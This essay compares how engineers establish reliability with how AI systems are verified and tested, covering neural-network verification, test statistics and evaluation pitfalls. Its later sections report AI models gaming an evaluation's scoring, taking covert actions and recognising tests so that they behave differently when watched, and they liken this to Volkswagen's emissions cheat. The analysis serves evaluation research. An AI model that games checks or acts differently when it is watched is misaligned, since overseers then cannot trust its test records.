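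Engine builders managed without thermodynamics, but they could only measure how much water an engine lifted per load of coal, not how much better any engine could be. By Carnot's reasoning, in its modern form, no engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn more than 19% of that heat into work. Boilers also kept exploding, and the United States began regulating those on steamboats in 1838, before thermodynamics existed.

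Propeller tests are a closer parallel to scaling laws. In his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti describes tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University in 1916. The theory of the time was too crude for designers to work out which propeller would suit a given aircraft. So Durand and Lesley made 48 model propellers that differed systematically in features such as pitch and blade width, and measured each one in a wind tunnel. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation, and argues that engineers use it to get useful data when they have no adequate theory.

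Developers who train a series of small models and fit a curve to the results work much like engineers who test small versions of hardware. Both start small because large versions cost too much, and both can choose a good design without being able to explain fully why it is good.

Durand and Lesley did have some theory, however. It couldn't give them a propeller's thrust, but it could tell them how to apply a model's thrust to a full-size propeller. If two propellers have the same shape and the same value of

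V/(nD)

where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter, then the air flows around them in nearly the same pattern, and in air of the same density the thrust is proportional to n²D⁴. Suppose a 0.9 m model turning 25 times a second in a wind of 15.75 m/s gives 40 newtons. Its ratio is 0.7. A propeller three times as large that turns 20 times a second has the same ratio at 37.8 m/s, and its thrust should be about 52 times greater, or 2,070 newtons. The rule ignores some effects of the air's stickiness and compressibility, so Durand and Lesley later compared their results with tests in flight.

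The propeller researchers also measured what aircraft designers needed to know, which was thrust and efficiency over a known range of speeds. Both change smoothly over that range. μP is the closest equivalent model builders have to the propeller rule, because it comes from theory and lets them take a step size that works well for a small network and apply it to a large one. But a developer who measures how often a small model gives dangerous advice has no similar rule for working out how often a large one will.

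## Proving properties of trained networks

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Formal verification uses proofs to check a system against its specification, and engineers developed it for written programs. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the tank's control program keeps the cooling valve open whenever the reading has reached 88 °C since it was last below 84 °C. The claim is true when the program starts, because there have been no readings yet. If a new reading is 88 °C or more, the program opens the valve. If it is between 84 and 88 °C, the program leaves the valve as it is, so the claim stays true if it was true before. If it is below 84 °C, the claim no longer requires an open valve. The claim therefore holds after every reading, however long the program runs.

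If the code contained the stray line that shuts the valve at exactly 91.3 °C, the argument would fail, and the engineer would find an error that tests can easily miss. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each used this kind of argument to prove a small program correct, Turing as early as 1948.

### Can a proof apply to a machine?

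In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that a proof can never guarantee how a program will perform. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. The proof about the control program, for example, assumes that the chip compares numbers correctly and that the motor turns the valve when it receives the signal.

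Ten computer scientists replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They complained that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since researchers did not claim that proofs absolutely guarantee what happens on hardware. Fetzer answered that two leading computer scientists, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had written as if proofs did. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. The remaining dispute was mostly over how much relative verification is worth.

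Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a very short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible in principle. If a specification is true whatever happens, every program meets it, including one running on a real machine. The argument succeeds, but no engineer could use the proof.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a more useful answer. Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets, and people rely on them because the model's predictions have come true. The cantilever formula is also a theorem, about an ideal beam. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, the kernel's speed,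 and whether the kernel does what they intended. Paulson also mentions researchers who found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, but only in its unverified parts.

Fetzer was right that a proof depends on a model of the machine. A valid proof about a program that divides numbers would not have prevented wrong answers on the faulty Pentium. But chips nearly always behave as documented, so the gap between the model and the machine is usually small for written software. It is also fairly small for trained networks, which run on the same chips. For these networks, the harder problems are finding the proof and deciding what to prove.

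### Bounds and cases

A network has no written branches for an engineer to follow, but each of its units can be on or off. Consider a network with two units,

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

where a and b lie between 0 and 1. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, can put whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Researchers call this bound propagation, and its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. So does the second unit's, and y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

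The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between a and b. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it adds the highest output of each unit, although the two units can't reach those outputs at the same time. The bound is correct but loose. If the specification required y to stay below 1.5, the verifier would find neither a proof nor a violation.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If a is at least b, the second unit outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. Two cases are enough here because one unit is on exactly when the other is off. In general, n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

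Tighter bounds can avoid some of this splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each unit by its line gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

which is the true maximum, without any cases. The best verifiers now work mainly with straight-line bounds and split a problem only where the bounds are too loose. Many units need no splitting anyway. If a lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the first unit is always on and the second always off. A small range of inputs is therefore much easier to verify than a large one.

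The two-unit controller for the tank can be verified in the same way. It sets the valve opening, in per cent, to 50 × max(0, T − 87) − 50 × max(0, T − 89). For readings from 89 to 150 °C, interval arithmetic places the opening somewhere between −2,950% and 3,150%, which is useless. But neither max(0, x) cuts anything off in this range, so the formula becomes

50(T − 87) − 50(T − 89) = 100

and the valve is fully open at every reading. This proof is as good as one about the written program. If the specification requires a fully open valve from 88 °C, the verifier will instead find a counterexample, because at 88 °C the valve is only half open.

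### Networks that keep aircraft apart

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied verification to 45 trained networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units. It takes in five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and outputs advice on whether to turn. Earlier tools built to verify networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

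Reluplex is based on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. To prove a property, Reluplex looks for a violation, such as an input where the intruder is far away and the network still advises a turn. It first allows some units to break the rule that their output is max(0, x). It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into on and off cases only when it has to. If it can show that no numbers satisfy all the conditions, the property holds. If it finds numbers that do, they are a counterexample.

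Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they checked always report no conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never report it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that certain small changes to particular inputs do not change the advice. These proofs cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, including those that no test flight would produce.

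The Reluplex paper showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case. This result concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. In the paper's experiments, Reluplex could ignore many of the units, which made the search far smaller.

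The aircraft networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original checks took from seconds to days and some did not finish. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is useful too, because it gives engineers the exact inputs on which to correct the network.

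### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have held this competition every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six sets of questions.

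| Networks | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a classifier of larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
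| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network, VGG16, was therefore easier to verify than some of the smallest, partly because some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, which classify images with the same kind of design as a language model, are hard to verify because their self-attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. This makes tight bounds harder to find than for units that are simply on or off. The people who set the questions about these transformers had also removed any that a simple method could answer.

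Even so, these transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Qwen3-235B has about three million times as many weights. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, because it leaves out most images with known counterexamples. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other questions.

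A proof about an image classifier also covers much less than one about the aircraft networks. It typically shows that the label stays the same under slight changes to the pixels of one photograph, like those used in adversarial examples. Each new photograph needs a new proof. No proof in the competition shows that a network recognises traffic signs or pedestrians in general, because nobody has written that property as a formula.

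The sentence classifiers have the same problem. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a separate language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples could be harmless. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and it applies only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produced the numbers.

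Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. One classifier in the competition labels 83.54% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.04% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label is right and that an attacker can't alter it by changing the pixel values by up to 2/255. A network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly, with proofs for 35.49%. The proofs cover every attack within the limit, not just those that someone has tried. But they take a lot of computing time. On six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

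Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner received one penalty, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network runs on rounded numbers. A property that barely holds in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the machine, a small instance of Fetzer's gap. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to output their proofs so that others can check them.

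### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, not just about the numbers it outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

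The specification for the tank is that the liquid stays below 90 °C. The world model could describe 1,000 kg of well-mixed water with a heater of at most 50 kilowatts, which warms the water by no more than 0.012 °C per second. Suppose the cooling valve takes up to 30 seconds to open, and once open removes heat faster than the heater supplies it. The two-unit controller calls for a fully open valve at every reading of 89 °C or above. If the water starts below 89 °C, it can warm by at most 0.36 °C past 89 °C before the valve is open, so it never exceeds 89.36 °C.

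A careful engineer would allow for sensor error. If the sensor can read up to 0.5 °C too low, the limit becomes 89.86 °C, and the guarantee still holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires this kind of caution in the world model, which must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the possibilities. The model does not have to describe the whole world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use.

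In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this idea, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to combine world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks from other AI systems.

### The world model and the world

The guarantee for the tank fails if somebody mounts the sensor beside the cold inlet, where it reads several degrees too low. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the tank is well mixed, which is false here. A larger allowance for sensor error would not help. With an allowance of just 1 °C, the calculated limit becomes 90.36 °C, and the engineer can no longer prove that the tank is safe even when it is.

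This problem gets worse as the surroundings become more complicated. One set of competition questions is about whether a trained controller keeps a small drone stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80, 68 of them with proofs. However, the drone's motion comes from another neural network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation holds.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out that people use machine learning mostly in open, changeable surroundings such as city traffic. Such surroundings are the hardest to model. Andrew Dickson objected on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that the most feared dangers from AI involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body. A chatbot's world model would also have to include how people react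 to what they read.

The other main difficulty is specifying what to prove. A proof that an AI system does no harm would need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has. Bensalem and colleagues add that developers want several properties at once, such as accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness, and that some of these conflict.

Supporters can answer that engineers have never had perfect models either, and that many useful systems have narrow tasks with clear limits. In a power grid, for example, engineers can state the limits on voltage and the load of each line as numbers. The competition included 69 questions about whether the predictions of networks trained to help run a grid could break such limits by more than an acceptable amount. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the questions and proved 62 of the properties.

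This answer is convincing for grids and tanks but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because the proposal's guarantees are strongest where engineers already know most about the surroundings. A guarantee based on a doubtful world model may still be worth having, because the makers have to write down their assumptions. For example, an inspector who reads "well-mixed" in the tank's world model knows to check where the sensor is.

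### Proofs written by AI

The labor required used to be a strong objection to formal verification. The original proof of seL4 covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. In a 2023 essay on provably safe systems, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that AI could remove this obstacle. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding the proof can be very hard. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write both a program and its proof, and then run the checker on the proof.

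Language models have become much better at proving programs correct. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications and asked existing language models to write programs that met them, along with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof work, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more detail. On the related task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

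AI systems can also write verifiers. Two people built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, using Anthropic's Claude Code over about two months. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track without a penalty. This is a good test record, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. If it output proofs for a separate program to check, users would not need to trust its code.

However, a checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. If an AI system also writes the specification, it might write one that is too weak, or even one that every program meets, like Ladkin's. People therefore still have to read and judge the specification, which may be long for a large program.

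These advances also concern written programs, and proving that the software around a language model is correct does not limit what the model will answer. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest solving this by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code with a proof. The two-unit controller would become a few lines of code, and the trigonometric algorithm for adding on a clock would also be easy to replace. But researchers have explained only small parts of any large language model, so they could not yet rewrite one this way.

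Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for whole systems with learned parts, and they doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real task. They would aim instead for a guarantee about how often the system fails in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows probabilistic guarantees, but the probability that a system used by the public will fail depends on which inputs people send, and no proof about the network can establish what those inputs will be.

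## What a test record shows

Nobody can prove what inputs a system will meet in use, but an engineer can run it on a sample of them and count the failures. If the tank's trained controller sets the valve wrongly in 12 of 1,000 trials, its failure rate is probably near 1.2%. Makers hope for zero failures, but that result is harder to interpret, because a controller that passes 300 trials may still fail on the next one.

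### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

when p is small. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. For 95% confidence, the engineer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

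p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can claim that the controller fails at most about 1% of the time, because a controller that failed exactly 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means a system worse than the claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is easily misread as the probability that this particular system is good. Suppose 99 of every 100 controllers from a workshop fail 1% of the time and the other one never fails. If an engineer picks one at random and it passes 300 trials, there is still an 83% chance that it is one of the bad ones.

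The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao analyse a model in which one failure can make another more likely on the next test, and find that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment extremely optimistic. In the extreme case, a system either passes everything or fails everything, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one. A developer who makes 30,000 test prompts by rewording 300 questions might claim a failure rate of at most 0.01%. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the evidence only supports a limit of 1%.

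### 275 million miles

American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because the developer would have to wait for about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

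Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts the 95% reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

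Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three fatalities in 271 million miles, and Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The cars may well be much safer on fatalities too, but the record can't yet show by how much.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and a fair comparison is difficult. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and allows for injury crashes that people never report to the police. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large advantage. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars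 crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the cars have had more trouble on freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in 2026 after some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It resumed the rides after making corrections. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway, and six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports Waymo's reply that the construction-zone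 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and that its cars still run on surface streets. Hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets had not shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane.

### A million years on test

Aircraft systems have to meet much stricter targets than car systems do. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment in airliners. Even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

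Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure would be

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

or more than a million years. With 10,000 units on test at once, the first failure would be expected after about 114 years. By the 3/n rule, a claim with 95% confidence would need about three times as long without any failure.

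Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, so they might hope to predict the final failure rate from how quickly it falls. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

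Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would want a long run without failures after every change. This is a serious difficulty for trained models, because further training on one input can change their answers to others.

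### How hardware engineers shorten the wait

To show directly that a pair of relief valves fails together at most once in 10⁸ demands, an engineer would need 300 million trials without a double failure, which is too many to run in practice. If the engineer assumes that the valves fail independently, it is enough to show that a single valve fails at most once in 10⁴ demands, which takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Even those trials may be unnecessary if other products already use the same valve and their owners have kept records.

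Physical models save more testing time. If a beam holds twice its rated load, the theory of elasticity gives good reason to expect it to hold smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this argument needs continuity and an identifiable stress, and that software normally has neither. A developer cannot choose a prompt more demanding than any that users will send and conclude from one good answer that the model will handle all the others safely.

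Hardware engineers also keep designs simple and change them in small steps, so most of each new product already has a test record. Programmers can do this too, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. So programmers can't calculate how much of an old program's record applies to a new one.

These methods have limits. Butler and Finelli note that nobody can prove independence, even for physical failures. The methods also leave out design faults, so Littlewood and Strigini reject the suggestion that engineers can solve the problem by building a complicated function in hardware instead of software. An equally complicated hardware version may be just as hard to validate as the software.

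### Adding earlier evidence to the tests

A software team usually has other evidence besides a test record, such as a proof of some property, a careful development process or a history of successful products. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes's theorem to work out how much this evidence adds.

In the simplest version of the formula, earlier evidence counts as hours already run without failure. An engineer who starts with no evidence and sees 1,000 clean hours should expect even odds that the program will run for another 1,000 hours without failure. If the earlier evidence is worth 10,000 hours, the engineer should expect even odds of another 11,000. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the engineer must start with evidence worth 999,000 hours, so the test contributes almost nothing.

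Few development methods have a record that could justify such a strong starting belief. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the engineer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next product will succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes, the probability that the next product will meet its target is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it will miss. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good process and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

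*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, applies this reasoning to cars. It argues that asking how much the mileage adds to earlier confidence is more realistic than starting from complete ignorance, as Kalra and Paddock did, because nobody would develop a driverless car without abundant precautions. Even so, the post finds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

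Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its main message still valid. Some targets had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in 10⁹ demands, compared with one in 10⁷ for an earlier reactor. They also corrected readers who cited them as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, below which no claim could be credible. They had proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

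Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would rather not use probabilities for design faults, because they think the numbers encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation showing low confidence in a system before it enters service is useful. The alternative is often a list of recommended practices, and they complain that hardly anyone collects evidence of how well those practices work. For example, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

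### Three billion prompts

Butler and Finelli mention one kind of system that engineers could test to extreme levels. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. They set such systems aside because real-time control systems don't work that way.

Language models are closer to this exception than aircraft are. A single prompt can be a complete test, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. By the 3/n rule, three billion prompts without a failure would support a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per prompt. Running them at 1,000 per second would take about five weeks. No builder of bridges or aircraft can test on a similar scale. Even with that failure probability, a service that answered a billion prompts a day could still average one failure a day.

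In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini expected faster simulated testing to shift doubts from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and the method of judging the results. For a language model, the choice of prompts is an equally serious problem.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. Suppose the tank's trained controller fails in 1% of cases when the inflow is very fast, and never otherwise. In a factory where fast inflow occurs in one case in 100,000, the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁷. In another factory, where it occurs in one case in ten, the rate is 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times as high. A failure bound calculated from a clean record in the first factory could therefore be far too low for the second.

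The tank's operational profile changes slowly, and its owner can measure it. A chatbot's profile changes whenever a new group of users arrives or someone connects it to a new tool. Developers can sample past conversations, but these include few examples of what people will start doing next month. Some users also deliberately search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A random test will almost certainly miss a dangerous answer that appears for only one prompt in 10¹², but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every day and publish it.

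A model that acts as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools, partly creates its own inputs. The next thing it reads may be the result of a command it has just run. A small change in its behaviour can therefore lead it into situations that the tests did not cover.

### Marking the answers

Anyone can read the thermometer when a relief valve opens in a heated bath, but judging the answer to a prompt may take an expert. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 5,700 years without a break to check three billion answers.

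Developers therefore use programs or other language models as judges, which make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, people will have three million false alarms to check. If it misses a random half of the real failures, a clean record supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n, which is not much worse. But if it never detects a certain kind of failure, more tests with that judge will not reveal it.

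How a test is scored can matter more than the number of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026 it reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting the way METR scored a task. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust. An engineer would not accept a method of measuring a beam's deflection that could give such different results from the same readings.

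Tests can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a model has solved them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise a score without any improvement in programming. There is no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of the faulty tests, which lower scores.

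### Cars that recognised a test

A beam bends the same amount under a given load whether or not an inspector is watching. A test can change a piece of hardware, as when the high-pressure test strengthened the metal in the Comet's cabin section, but the pressure caused that change, and the cabin could not distinguish a test from a flight.

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official measurements were accurate only for how the cars behaved in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference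 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

People at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, since test prompts often have a recognisable style and the training data include discussions of AI testing. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

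There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also contained more references to being tested, and experiments that altered this reasoning indicated that such references made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

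The problem persisted. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that Apollo had examined an early version of the model and found that it often remarked on being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's behavior without substantial further experiments.

Test awareness weakens the 3/n rule, and more testing does not fix this. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean tests are then evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, so the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. To correct the limit, developers would need to know the share of recognised tests, but a model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised one. If it recognised every test, the record would provide no evidence about ordinary use. Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations,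 much as the West Virginia researchers took their instruments onto the road.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The 3/n rule uses only whether each test passed. An engineer who loads a beam also learns from the deflection how close the beam came to its limit. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to get similar information from language models.

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to produce a particular dangerous text, even if it never does so in a test. For behaviour that can take many forms, they can estimate the probability by running the same prompt many times. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. Each time the number of prompts is multiplied by a given factor, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by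 a roughly constant factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the dangerous text with a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and the worst of 10,000 prompts with a probability of e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. If the exponent halves again with each further hundredfold increase in prompts, the worst of a million will have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst of 100 million a probability of e⁻², or 14%. Testers may have seen no failures in the first 10,000 prompts, yet the trend predicts that some user will eventually find a prompt that often produces the dangerous text.

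Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to make them. For dangerous requests, such as questions about making harmful chemicals, 86% of the forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value. A structural engineer would find this very imprecise, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But it is far more informative than a clean record, which gives only an upper limit and does not show how quickly the risk grows with use.

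The method depends on someone naming the behaviour beforehand and on later prompts coming from the same source as earlier ones. A forecast based on students' chemistry questions would be a poor guide to what the model will tell someone who has spent a month trying to get a recipe for poison from it.

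## Experiments on behaviour and training

Some researchers look for behaviour that nobody has named beforehand by studying trained models much as biologists study animals. They watch what a model does, guess at a cause, change one thing and watch again.

Computer scientists ran experiments long before today's models. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the text of their Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon describe every new program as an experiment, because its builders learn something from watching it run. They also insist that programs are not black boxes, since people designed them and a researcher can open one up and relate its structure to its behaviour. If a program that searches for proofs gets lost among too many possibilities, its builders can find the flaw by reading the program after a few runs, without testing 100 copies to establish the problem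 statistically.

Reading a trained model's weights seldom reveals a flaw. Researchers therefore need statistics, which Newell and Simon could do without. They have to test many prompts, train several copies of the model and use control groups.

### Why a chatbot flatters

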